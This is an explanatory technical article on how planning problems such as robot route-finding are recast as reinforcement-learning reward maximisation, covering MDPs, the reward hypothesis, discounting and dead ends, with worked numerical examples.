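# Planning as reinforcement learning: how sequential decision problems are recast as reward maximisation, and where the recasting fails

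## Planning problems, rewards and the claim that one covers the other

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for courses of action, such as a route through a city, an order in which to load a lorry, or a winning line in a game. Reinforcement learning, a neighbouring branch, studies how an agent can collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. Many researchers hold that reinforcement learning covers planning, because any planning problem can be given a reward such that collecting the most reward amounts to solving the problem. Recasting a planning problem means translating it into reward maximisation in this way.

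### A robot and five rooms

A planning problem specifies a set of states, the actions available in them, the effects of those actions, a starting point and a goal. For example, a robot has to get from the hall to the workshop in a house whose five rooms form a ring. The hall has one door to the kitchen and another to the study. The kitchen opens onto the workshop. The study opens onto a landing, which also opens onto the workshop.

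Planners usually write such a problem in logic. *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024) explains the notation for readers outside the field. A state is a set of true facts, such as in(robot, hall), and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions and lists of the facts it adds and deletes. For example, move(robot, hall, kitchen) requires in(robot, hall), deletes that fact and adds in(robot, kitchen). The goal is a formula, here in(robot, workshop), and any state that satisfies it is acceptable. If every door works, a solution is a list of actions, such as move(robot, hall, kitchen) followed by move(robot, kitchen, workshop).

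Now suppose that the door between kitchen and workshop sticks, and a push opens it only one time in three. The two-item list is no longer enough, because it doesn't cover what the robot should do when the door stays shut. The standard model for problems with random outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (the rooms), actions (the doors to try), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a numerical reward R(s, a, s′) for each step. Here the reward is −1 for every attempt to go through a door, successful or not, and the run ends when the robot reaches the workshop.

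"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the modeller chooses what goes into the state. If the sticking door loosened a little with each push, adding the number of pushes so far to the state would make the model Markov again.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one action per state. "From the hall take the kitchen door, and in the kitchen keep pushing" is a policy, and so is "go round by the study". The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward for every step of delay:

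G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy, written V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards. Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. For a policy π that picks action a = π(s), it reads

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the workshop has value 0 because the run ends there. In words, the value of a room is the reward for the next step plus the value of wherever the robot lands, averaged over the possibilities.

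In the example, without discounting (γ = 1), a robot that keeps pushing in the kitchen receives a reward of −1 for each push and stays in the kitchen with probability ⅔. So V(kitchen) = −1 + ⅔V(kitchen), which gives V(kitchen) = −3. Going from the hall through the kitchen therefore has value −4. The route through the study is longer on the map, but it takes three certain moves and has value −3, so it is better.

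To find the best policy, we replace the fixed action in the equation with the best available action, so the value of the hall becomes −3, the larger of −4 and −3. In the kitchen, the same step compares pushing on, worth −3, with going back and round, worth −4, so a robot that has ended up there should stay and push. An optimal policy covers such cases, whereas a plan written as a list covers only the states along its own path.

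With γ = 0.9, the study route is worth −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71 and the kitchen route −3.25, so the study route is still preferred. If the robot paces between two rooms for ever, its discounted rewards of −1 per step sum to −10, whereas without discounting they have no finite sum.

### A problem and a family of methods

People use "reinforcement learning" for two things that are often confused. One is the problem just described, finding a policy with the highest expected return. The other is a family of methods that learn a policy by trial and error, often without a model of the environment. A robot using Q-learning, a well-known method of this kind, would estimate the return for each pair of room and door, try doors, and adjust the estimate slightly after each attempt, without ever needing to know the figure of one in three.

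An MDP can also be solved without learning. Value iteration, a technique from the 1950s, starts with a guess at the value of every state and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge. It requires the transition probabilities but no experience. Trial-and-error learning can solve the same MDP. The claim of generality is about the problem, so showing that trial and error is a very slow way to cross a house exposes a fault in that method but does not weaken the claim.

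Traditionally, a planner starts with a known model, a goal and a cost for each action, while a reinforcement learner starts in an unknown environment, discovers rewards by receiving them, and usually discounts future rewards. Chen and colleagues treat the difference in knowledge as a matter of degree, and distinguish five levels of access an agent may have to its MDP.

| Level of access | What the agent has | The robot's situation |
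|---|---|---|
| Continuing | No model, and a single life without restarts | It finds out about doors by trying them, once and for all |
| Episodic | No model, but the world resets after each run | Someone carries it back to the hall every time |
| Generative | The rewards, and a simulator that it can query from any state | It can rehearse in a simulated house |
| Analytic | Exact probabilities and rewards | It knows that one push in three opens the door |
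| Structured | Exact probabilities and rewards in a compact description | It also has the general definition of "move", which covers any house |

Planning in the traditional sense lives in the last row. Most reinforcement learning research lives in the second.

The difference between goals and rewards seems less fundamental. Chen and colleagues fold goals into the MDP by making the goal states terminal and turning action costs into negative rewards, as the example did. They add that a discounted problem that never ends can be converted into an equivalent undiscounted one that does. So for a single destination with a cost per move, goals and rewards are nearly two notations for the same thing. Whether this holds for everything a person might want from an agent is a much bigger question, and the proposed answers vary considerably in strength.

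### How strong is the claim?

The ambition dates back to at least 1992, when Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the modern field, remarked that reinforcement learning is in a sense "the whole AI problem in a microcosm" (quoted in Abel and Herrmann's 2025 lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*).

In a blog post, *Why Reinforcement Learning is Important*, the machine learning researcher John Langford argued that reinforcement learning is a good, general way to state problems. Langford advised stating a problem as simply as possible, without anticipating the solution, before thinking about how to solve it. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation and a reward at each step, and looks for a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Langford wrote that this formulation captures "almost any (all?) AI problems", and asked whether any other was as general. Langford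 also wrote that solving the problem in full generality is impossible, so it is sensible to simplify it or settle for relative guarantees.

In Langford's formulation, the observation, the reward and the agent's choice of action may all depend on the entire history of the run. The MDP is a common simplification in which the latest observation summarises that history. A reward that depends on the whole history can express far more than a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. For example, the robot could receive a reward for reaching the workshop only if it had stopped at the kitchen on the way. A Markov reward cannot express this condition if the states are only rooms.

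The drawback of the extra freedom is that the number of possible histories grows very quickly as runs get longer. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give this as one reason for studying only Markov rewards, since they doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Markov rewards are also the standard in the field. The claim is therefore easiest to defend for history-based rewards, which are the hardest to use, and becomes more interesting when the reward has to be Markov.

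Sutton's own version, the reward hypothesis, holds that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The usual citations are Sutton (2004) and a later lecture by Michael Littman. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the hypothesis matters. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that is right, and every goal is a reward to maximise, then solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI. It may also be necessary, according to a footnote in the paper, since a system that could achieve every goal would be maximising expected reward at least implicitly.

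The hypothesis is also vague, since much of it depends on what "well thought of" means. Bowling and colleagues replace it with a precise statement about preferences and prove that this statement holds only when those preferences satisfy certain axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the implicit assumptions that have shaped the field, and proposes relaxing it.

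In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose a different and bolder thesis, that an agent has intelligence, and the various abilities that go with it, because these help it to collect as much reward as possible. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs perception to identify good nuts, planning to choose where to hide them, memory to find them again, and enough social sense to bluff about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, and might even have to encourage small children to make less mess. On this view, such abilities arise because the reward is hard to collect without them, so nobody has to specify them one by one.

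Sutton's reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while Silver and colleagues ask which abilities pursuing a reward would produce. Either claim could be true without the other. A simple reward for cleanliness might produce a great deal of intelligence even if no reward could express certain other goals. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup therefore did not contradict themselves by co-writing *Reward is enough* in the same year that they, Abel and others proved that Markov rewards cannot express certain tasks.

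The reward hypothesis is the claim that matters for planning, because planning starts with a given goal and the question is whether a reward can represent it. The bolder thesis also depends on how rich the environment is. In a McGill University lecture on the article, also called *Reward is Enough*, the speaker concedes that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not nearly rich enough, and looks to the natural world instead. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputes the thesis.

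### Why anyone would want one format

The best argument for recasting is that it describes very different problems in the same terms. Finding a route, tidying up empty cans with a robot and playing chess can each be written as states, actions, probabilities and rewards, and the same Bellman equation then applies to all three. An improvement to value iteration or Q-learning therefore benefits all of them, as does a result proved for finite MDPs.

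A related attraction of reward maximisation is that nobody has to write a new solver for each problem. But planners already had this advantage, and Chen and colleagues count it among the main benefits of planning languages such as PDDL. An engineer writes a model in the language and gives it to a general-purpose planner that others have optimised for years. This is a reason to have a standard format, but it does little to show that the format should contain a reward.

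A goal formula only divides states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. A designer can use a reward to specify also that one failure is worse than another, or that a faster success is worth a certain amount of risk. Because the learner only has to receive the reward, this approach also works when no one can write the model, the situation that PDDL planners handle worst.

Silver and colleagues also argue that studying each ability as the solution to its own special problem leaves out why an agent should have that ability. An animal that can tell crocodiles from logs is solving a classification problem, but it has the ability because it would otherwise get eaten. The McGill lecture gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Earlier work on Go had treated the shapes of stones, local tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaGo's single objective was to win as often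 as possible, and it learned to handle all of these together.

Go is a good example but a favourable one, because its rules determine who has won, so reward and goal coincide exactly. These arguments show that a matching reward is useful when one exists, but not that every goal has one. They would be just as good if the reward hypothesis were false for some goals.

### When is a recasting faithful?

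Whether the hypothesis is true depends heavily on what it takes for a reward to "stand for" a goal. The literature uses several standards, and the same reward can meet one but fail another.

The weakest version of the claim requires only that some policy that is best for the goal also maximises the expected return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that this is rather trivial, because any policy that assigns one fixed action to each state is optimal under some Markov reward. For example, the reward can be 0 whenever the robot takes the door that the desired policy prescribes, and −1 whenever it takes any other. A robot that follows the policy then gets a return of 0, and one that strays gets less. But the designer has to know the right door for every room before writing this reward, so the planning problem must already be solved.

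The weak standard also doesn't distinguish between suboptimal behaviours. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal square and a square on fire. If the task is just "reach the goal as quickly as possible", it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the starting square, though most people would want it to.

A stronger standard is therefore that the reward must rank policies in the same order as the goal does. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π from the start. The reward meets this standard if, for every pair of policies, J(π₁) < J(π₂) exactly when π₂ is better than π₁ for the goal. The house example shows how a reward can meet the weaker standard but not this one. Suppose the designer wants to keep the robot away from the sticking door, and so sets a reward of −10 for going from the hall into the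 kitchen and −1 for every other attempt. With γ = 0.9, the three policies discussed so far compare as follows.

| Policy | −1 for every attempt | −10 for entering the kitchen from the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Round by the study | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| Through the kitchen, pushing until the door opens | −3.25 | −12.25 |
| Pacing between hall and study for ever | −10 | −10 |

Both rewards rank the study route first, but the second ranks endless pacing above the kitchen route, even though the kitchen route gets the robot to the workshop and pacing never does.

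This matters because agents in complex environments mostly do not find the best policy. Skalse and Abate give this as their main reason for preferring the ranking standard, since the reward then has to put the imperfect policies that an algorithm might actually produce in the right order. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) adopt the ranking standard on similar grounds in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of stating an objective.

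One can object that designers don't have a complete ranking in mind, since few have a view on which of two hopeless policies is worse. Abel and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer specify only a partial ordering, or just a set of acceptable policies that must all rank above the rest. That seems a sensible relaxation, though the designer must still specify more than a single best policy.

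The strongest standard requires a single reward function to rank the policies correctly in every environment, whatever the transition probabilities are. Suppose that someone repairs the sticking door. The kitchen route now takes two certain moves and should rank first. It does under the plain reward of −1 per attempt, with a return of −1.9 against −2.71 for the study route. The reward with the kitchen charge still reflects how the old door behaved. It gives the kitchen route a return of −10.9, so the robot keeps taking the longer route through the study.

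Skalse and Abate call a match contingent when it holds under one particular set of transition probabilities, and robust when it holds under all of them. When Subramani and colleagues say that one formalism can express everything another can "in all environments", they allow a different objective for each environment, so they apply the ranking standard to one environment at a time. This is weaker than the strongest standard, which requires the same objective to work in every environment.

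The idea of a goal gives one reason to want a single reward that captures a task across environments. Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over what happens, without reference to the environment, which only limits what can happen. For example, a wish to be in the workshop does not change when a carpenter fixes a door. Such a reward would also be useful in practice, because a learner often enters places its designer has never seen. But it is hard to find. Abel and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, a Markov reward can capture the task in each of several environments, but no single reward can do so in all of them. A designer with such a task has to know which environment the agent will face before writing the reward. Skalse and Abate regard that as contrary to the spirit of reinforcement learning, which is largely meant for stating tasks in environments that nobody has modelled.

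## Turning a destination into a reward: route finding without chance

A destination is the easiest kind of goal to turn into a reward, especially when every action has one certain outcome. Planners call problems with such actions classical. Suppose the sticking door has been repaired, so every door in the house now opens at the first attempt. The robot is in the workshop and has to fetch a parcel from the hall. It can go through the kitchen, which takes two moves each way, or through the landing and the study, which takes three. Picking up the parcel takes one more action, so the kitchen plan has five steps and the study plan has seven.

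### Building the model part by part

*Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (Gehring, Asai and colleagues, 2021) defines a classical problem by its objects, predicates, actions, initial state and goal condition. Applying the predicates to the objects gives the possible facts. Here there are eleven: five for the room the robot is in, five for the room the parcel is in, and one for the robot holding the parcel. In the initial state, in(robot, workshop) and in(parcel, hall) are true. The goal condition requires both in(robot, workshop) and holding(robot, parcel).

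Picking up the parcel in the hall requires in(robot, hall) and in(parcel, hall), deletes in(parcel, hall) and adds holding(robot, parcel). If ADD(a) and DEL(a) are the facts that an action a adds and deletes, taking it in state s leads to the state

s′ = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a),

which is the old set of facts without the deleted ones and with the added ones. A plan solves the problem if each action is possible when its turn comes and the last state contains every goal fact.

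*Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias* (Fern, Yoon and Givan, 2011) shows that converting this description to an MDP is almost mechanical. Each set of facts becomes a state. Eleven facts make 2,048 sets, but only ten can occur here, because the robot is in one of five rooms and the parcel is either in the hall or in the robot's grip. Being in the workshop with the parcel and being there without it are different states, so a policy can have the robot stop in one and leave in the other. The actions stay the same. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is 1 for the state that the formula gives and 0 for all others, and every run begins in the initial state.

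Fern and colleagues want one policy for a whole family of problems, so they also write the goal into the state. Every predicate gets a second version with the letter g in front. If a state contains gholding(robot, parcel), the robot has to end up holding the parcel. No action changes these goal facts, so the MDP consists of disconnected pieces, one for each goal. A designer with only one goal can leave the goal facts out.

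The run must end when the robot reaches a goal state or, equivalently, the robot must stay there for ever with a reward of 0. Otherwise it could keep leaving and returning to collect the reward for arriving. For example, if the robot received 1 each time it entered the workshop with the parcel, and γ = 0.9, it could raise its return from 0.66 to 3.45 by repeatedly stepping out into the kitchen and coming back.

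The designer also has to decide what happens when the robot tries something impossible, such as picking up the parcel when it is in another room. Classical planning forbids an action whose preconditions fail, whereas a textbook MDP allows every action in every state. The cleanest solution is to remove the action from the states where it is impossible. Fern and colleagues instead let it do nothing, so the robot stays where it is and uses up a step. If each step has a reward of −1, the best policy never does this, so both versions have the same solution. But Gehring and colleagues, who remove impossible actions, point out that a learner exploring at random can waste many attempts on them if they are left in.

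Another option is to send the robot to an extra state with a large penalty, but the designer then has to choose how large. At −1 per step and γ = 0.9, even the shorter route to the parcel has a return of −4.10, so with a penalty of only −3 the robot would do better to break the rules at once. A penalty of −10 is always enough at this discount factor, because discounted rewards of −1 per step never total less than −10. Without discounting, no fixed penalty is large enough for every map.

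### Two ways to write the reward

There are two standard ways to encode the goal, which Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, calls the goal-reward and action-penalty representations. With a goal reward, the robot receives 1 for the step that reaches the goal and 0 for every other step. With an action penalty, it receives −1 for every step. A plan that reaches the goal in n steps has the return

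γⁿ⁻¹ with the goal reward, and

−(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) with the action penalty.

For the parcel, this gives the following returns.

| Plan | Goal reward, γ = 0.9 | Action penalty, γ = 0.9 | Goal reward, γ = 1 | Action penalty, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the kitchen, 5 steps | 0.656 | −4.10 | 1 | −5 |
| Through the study, 7 steps | 0.531 | −5.22 | 1 | −7 |
| Never bringing the parcel back | 0 | −10 | 0 | No finite sum |

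With discounting, both encodings select the kitchen. At γ = 0.9, the action-penalty return is always 9 times the goal-reward return, minus 10, and a similar linear relation holds for any other discount factor below 1. The two encodings therefore rank all policies, including bad ones, in the same order on every map. If all outcomes are certain, either encoding meets the strongest standard of a faithful recasting for the goal of arriving in as few steps as possible.

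Without discounting, every plan that reaches the goal earns the same reward, however long it takes. Koenig therefore notes that this encoding needs discounting if the agent is to learn shortest paths. But if the robot only has to arrive, at any time, discounting adds a preference for speed that the designer didn't ask for. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about runs that end on success, and notes that setting γ = 1 removes the preference. Discounting is harmless if all runs have the same length and the reward comes at the end, because it shrinks every success by the same factor.

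The action penalty finds shortest paths with or without discounting. Koenig notes that omitting discounting has a small practical advantage because the values are then whole numbers, which a computer can store exactly. Discounted values become hard to tell apart when the goal is far away. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) gives the example of a reward of 1 a thousand steps ahead, which is worth about 0.00004 at γ = 0.99. With the action penalty at the same discount, a plan of a thousand steps has a return of −99.996, and never arriving has a return of −100. The plan still ranks higher, but a learner with even slightly wrong estimates will not detect the difference.

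### Where the equivalence ends

Planners usually minimise a total cost, and steps often differ in cost. In principle this changes little, since a cost is a negative reward. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that minimising cost and maximising reward are equivalent when the rule that combines a run's step costs into a single score is linear. Reversing the sign of every step cost then reverses the sign of the score, so the policies that minimise the original score are exactly those that maximise the new one. The total cost, the discounted cost, the long-run average and the expected values of all these are linear.

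The equivalence can fail when a route is scored by its highest-cost step, which is not a linear score. Suppose one route has steps costing 3 and 3, and another has steps costing 1 and 5. Minimising the largest cost selects the first route. With the signs reversed, the largest number is −3 on the first route and −1 on the second, so maximising it wrongly selects the second.

The theorem pairs total cost with total reward, and discounted cost with discounted reward. Feeding a planner's costs into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm pairs total cost with discounted reward, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose a courier can reach a town by ferry, in a single step costing 6, or by road, in seven steps costing 1 each. A planner chooses the ferry, because 6 is less than 7. With γ = 0.9, the ferry still costs 6, because the first step is not discounted, but the road costs about 5.22,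 so the agent takes the road.

Raising γ above about 0.948 corrects the order on this map. On any finite map with positive costs, a discount factor close enough to 1 correctly ranks the routes that reach the destination, but how close it must be depends on the map. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total for steps costing 1 each never exceeds 10, so a road with a million steps would rank above a ferry costing 11. The discounted recasting of a problem with unequal costs is therefore faithful only in some environments. A designer could cancel the discount by recording in the state how many steps have been taken and scaling up later costs to match, but at γ = 0.9 the multiplier would exceed 30,000 by the hundredth step.

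Discounting can even lead the agent to ignore a goal that it could certainly reach. In an example from Georgiev and colleagues, a robot starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. It can move left or right, and a move from position x costs x + 1. Going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing left against the end of the line keeps the robot at 0 and costs 1 per step for ever, for an infinite total. With γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 10 for staying put and 11.43 for reaching the goal, so the best policy keeps the robot at 0. The same happens for any discount factor below about 0.916. With γ = 0.9, a robot that started at position 2 would go on to the goal, because returning to 0 and staying there would cost more.

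Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever a problem has a route to the goal and a loop that avoids it, some choice of positive costs and discount factor makes the best discounted policy miss the goal. This can't happen if every step has the same cost and nothing is random, because any finite number of steps then has a lower total discounted cost than an endless run. With random outcomes, discounting can make the best policy miss a reachable goal even when the reward is −1 per step, as Koenig and Liu (2002) show in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*.

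Discounting describes some problems correctly, though Georgiev and colleagues call it "a kind of mathematical hack". They want costs to measure something real, such as time, energy or money, and they object to designers adjusting rewards until the algorithm behaves as intended. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) mentions rewards that the agent can invest once it has earned them, and processes that may stop at any step with probability 1 − γ, such as a robot that can break down. If the courier's van had a one in ten chance of breaking down after each step, and a breakdown ended the costs, preferring the road would be correct. Neither justification applies to ordinary route finding. Discounting isn't needed to make the sum converge either, because the total cost of a route that arrives is finite. Deep reinforcement learning still nearly always uses discounting because it makes training more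 stable.

Another common change is to repeat the task. A planner solves a problem once, but a learner usually practises in episodes, returning to the start each time it reaches the goal. Georgiev and colleagues model this as an endless run in which the robot earns a bonus at every arrival and minimises its average cost per step. This average is (L − B)/S, where L is the total cost of a trip, S is its number of steps including the return to the start, and B is the bonus. The trip with the lowest total cost is not always the best one to repeat. It remains optimal only if its average cost per step is no higher than that of any other trip or any loop that avoids the goal.

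Suppose the cheapest trip has five moves costing 1 each, a shortcut has two moves costing 4 each, and the robot can also idle at a cost of 0.1 per step. With a bonus of B, the average cost per step is (5 − B)/6 for the cheapest trip, (8 − B)/3 for the shortcut and 0.1 for idling. If the bonus is below 4.4, idling is best. If it is above 11, the shortcut is best, because it lets the robot collect the bonus more often. The repeated problem has the same solution as the original only when the bonus is between these values.

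### Solving the same problem with different algorithms

With undiscounted costs, the Bellman equation is one that planners have used for decades. Write C(s) for the lowest total cost of reaching the goal from state s, which is the value of s with its sign reversed. In a deterministic problem,

C(s) = min over a of [cost(s, a) + C(s′)],

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Value iteration and Q-learning can both find C, and so can Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic method for shortest paths. Dijkstra's algorithm is faster than value iteration because it works outwards from the goal and settles the states in order of cost. When outcomes are certain, a single observation of a move is as good as many, so Georgiev and colleagues replace the small adjustments of ordinary Q-learning with a full update at every step. They prove that this version finds the exact values after finitely many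 updates, provided that the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

They then compared the methods on grid mazes unknown to the robot. To make the comparison fair, the robot had to explore the whole maze before using Dijkstra's algorithm or value iteration. On a representative maze, exploring and running Dijkstra's algorithm took 2.5 milliseconds on average, and value iteration took 56. Q-learning took 334 milliseconds when the robot always chose the action that looked best. It found the best route from the start, but in 100 runs it never found the correct values for the whole maze. When nine moves in ten were exploratory, it found those values in every run, but it took 250 times as long as Dijkstra's algorithm and about 46 times as many actions.

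Small deterministic mazes suit planners particularly well, because trying each move once is enough to learn the map. But all the methods were minimising the same objective, so the gap between them reflects how they search and is not evidence against the recasting.

### From rewards back to goals

Researchers often treat reaching a goal as a special case of maximising reward. *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, a 2026 blog post from the machine learning conference ICLR, shows that any problem with discounted rewards can also be turned into a problem of reaching a goal. The construction scales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and adds two states, success and failure, which the agent can never leave. At each step, the agent moves as before with probability γ. With probability (1 − γ)r, where r is the scaled reward for that step, it goes to the success state, and with the remaining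 probability, (1 − γ)(1 − r), it goes to the failure state.

To succeed at step t, the agent has to survive the first t − 1 steps, which has probability γᵗ⁻¹, and then go to the success state. Adding up over all steps gives

P(success) = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

which is the expected return multiplied by a constant. A policy that maximises the chance of success therefore maximises the return, and all other policies keep their order too.

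In the parcel example with the action penalty, each step on the way has a reward of −1 and each step of waiting at the goal has a reward of 0. Scaling adds 1 to every reward, so these become 0 and 1. The run now has a one in ten chance of stopping at each step, and the robot succeeds if the parcel is back before the run stops. The chance of success is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 via the kitchen and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 via the study. The robot has to wait at the goal in this version because adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if all runs have the same number of steps. If the run ended on arrival, every route would have a scaled return of 0.

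Turning the route problem into a reward problem keeps it deterministic. The reverse translation represents the size of a reward as a probability, so it introduces chance even when nothing in the house is random. According to the post, this makes learning harder because the outcome of each run becomes noisier and the agent no longer receives any reward along the way.

The post tests this on Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 squares where the agent gets −1 per step, −100 for stepping onto a cliff and 0 at the goal. Ordinary Q-learning on the original rewards soon succeeded every time, while four goal-reaching methods did poorly on the converted problem. The scaling probably contributed. It gives an ordinary step a reward of 0.99 and a step at the goal a reward of 1, which are hard to tell apart when the agent sees them only as random successes. In River Swim, where the agent has to keep trying to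 swim right despite likely failures, goal-reaching Q-learning was slower than ordinary Q-learning on short rivers but did at least as well on long ones.

An older translation covers agents that cannot fully observe their state. Bonet and Geffner (2009), in *Solving POMDPs*, subtract every reward from a constant K larger than all of them, which turns rewards into positive costs. They then remove the discount factor and add a target state that each step reaches with probability 1 − γ. For every policy, the old return equals K/(1 − γ) minus the new expected cost, so this translation also preserves the whole ranking of policies. The target is a goal only in a formal sense, because the agent reaches it at a random time independent of its actions, and only the cost it accumulates before then matters.

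Bonet and Geffner conclude that goal problems are more expressive than discounted ones, because every discounted problem has an equivalent goal problem but the reverse does not hold. For example, an agent that never reaches its goal can accumulate an infinite total cost, whereas a discounted return always stays within fixed limits, so no rescaling can match the two. The extra expressive power comes from dropping the discount factor. A goal problem with costs is itself a problem of maximising undiscounted reward, by the sign reversal that Georgiev and colleagues analyse. Neither formulation is therefore more basic in what it can express, and a designer can choose whichever is easier to write or solve. Translating a discounted problem into a goal problem also doesn't help with a goal that no reward can represent, because the translation needs a reward to start from.

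## Chance, delay and dead ends: when reaching the goal is uncertain

When moves have random outcomes, the same policy can take three steps on one run and thirty on the next. Planners usually look for the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, and call this the stochastic shortest path problem, of which the house with the sticking door was an example. As before, the recasting uses a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, and it works well as long as the robot can always recover from bad luck. If it can't, the goal of reaching the workshop is no longer enough to determine which policy is best.

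### The stochastic shortest path problem

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define the problem as an MDP with costs and goal states. The lowest expected cost C(s) of reaching the goal from state s satisfies

C(s) = min over a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · C(s′)].

This is the equation for certain outcomes with an average over the possible next states.

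The standard theory needs two assumptions. The first is that at least one policy is proper, meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. "Keep pushing the kitchen door" is a proper policy, although no fixed number of pushes is sure to open the door. The chance that it is still shut falls below 2% after ten pushes and approaches zero with more.

The second assumption is that a policy has infinite expected cost from any state where it might never reach the goal. Pacing between the hall and the study satisfies this, because every step costs 1. The assumption would fail if waiting in the hall cost nothing, because the robot could then stay there for ever at a total cost of 0, less than the 3 it costs to go round by the study.

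Under these assumptions, the policy with the lowest expected cost always reaches the goal, because any policy that might never arrive has infinite expected cost. The designer therefore doesn't have to trade the probability of arriving against the expected cost. These assumptions suit navigation when the worst outcome is a delay caused by something like a stuck door or a slipping wheel. The costs can then measure time or energy directly.

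A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. Kolobov and colleagues give the examples of robots in buildings with staircases and rovers on Mars. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) also defines dead ends relative to a policy. Under that definition, a hall is a dead end for a robot whose policy makes it pace there forever, even if a better policy would get it out.

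If the robot can be sure of avoiding the dead ends from where it starts, minimising expected cost still selects a policy that reaches the goal. But value iteration no longer converges, because it updates every state and the cost of a dead end grows without limit. Kolobov and colleagues show that heuristic search can still solve the problem. It works outwards from the starting state and follows only the policies with the lowest estimated cost so far, so it stops exploring dead ends as their estimated costs rise. If every policy carries some risk of a dead end, though, they all have infinite expected cost, and minimising it gives no way to choose between them.

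### Two routes and a pit

Suppose a robot has two routes to its goal. Route A takes 10 steps and always succeeds. Route B takes 2 steps and ends either at the goal or in a pit the robot can't leave, each with probability 0.5. Which route is better depends on what the designer means by reaching the goal.

| Objective | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of arrival | 1 | 0.5 | A |
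| Fewest expected steps, if the run ends in the pit | 10 | 2 | B |
| Fewest expected steps, if the robot pays for every step spent in the pit | 10 | Infinite | A |
| Highest probability of arrival within 5 steps | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Highest discounted goal reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.45 | B |

In the second row, the designer ends the run when the robot falls into the pit and adds no penalty for the fall. The pit is then as good as the goal, because both end the step penalties. Penalising every step in the pit corrects this, but only because route A is perfectly safe. If A had even a one in a million chance of failing, both routes would have an infinite expected penalty.

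Minimising expected cost can go further wrong when some actions have negative costs. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example in which the safest policies reach the goal 95% of the time, and the lowest expected cost among them is 1.1. Another policy reaches the goal only 5% of the time, but its first action has a cost of −1, and staying in the dead end has zero cost. Its expected cost is −0.9, so an agent minimising expected cost would choose it over the safest policies.

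The objective with a time limit is also reasonable, for example if the robot is delivering something that melts. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) treats it as a separate problem from minimising expected length and recommends it to risk-averse people. A planner can solve it by adding the number of steps taken to the state and then maximising the probability of arriving within the limit. In the example, this objective leads the planner to choose the dangerous route, even though it sounds cautious, because route A can't meet the deadline.

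### What a discount factor implies about delay and failure

With the goal reward (last row of the table), the return is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 for route A and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for route B. The robot therefore takes route B, which has an even chance of never reaching the goal, even though route A is certain to reach it.

With this reward, reaching the goal k steps later multiplies the expected return by γᵏ, as does multiplying the probability of success by γᵏ. The discount factor therefore determines how much risk of failure the robot will accept to save time. Route A takes 8 steps longer than route B, and 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so at γ = 0.9 the robot prefers B whenever B succeeds more than 43% of the time. At γ = 0.99, B would have to succeed more than 92% of the time.

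If B succeeds half the time, the robot chooses A when γ is above about 0.917. If A took 100 steps, γ would have to be above about 0.993. A designer who doesn't know the map therefore can't be sure that any given discount factor is high enough.

Giving −1 per step instead of a reward at the goal doesn't help. At γ = 0.9, a robot that falls into the pit and stays there forever gets a return of −10 from that moment, so discounting puts a finite penalty on falling in, and nobody chose its size. Route A then has a return of −6.51 and route B a return of −5.95. Koenig and Liu described this kind of failure.

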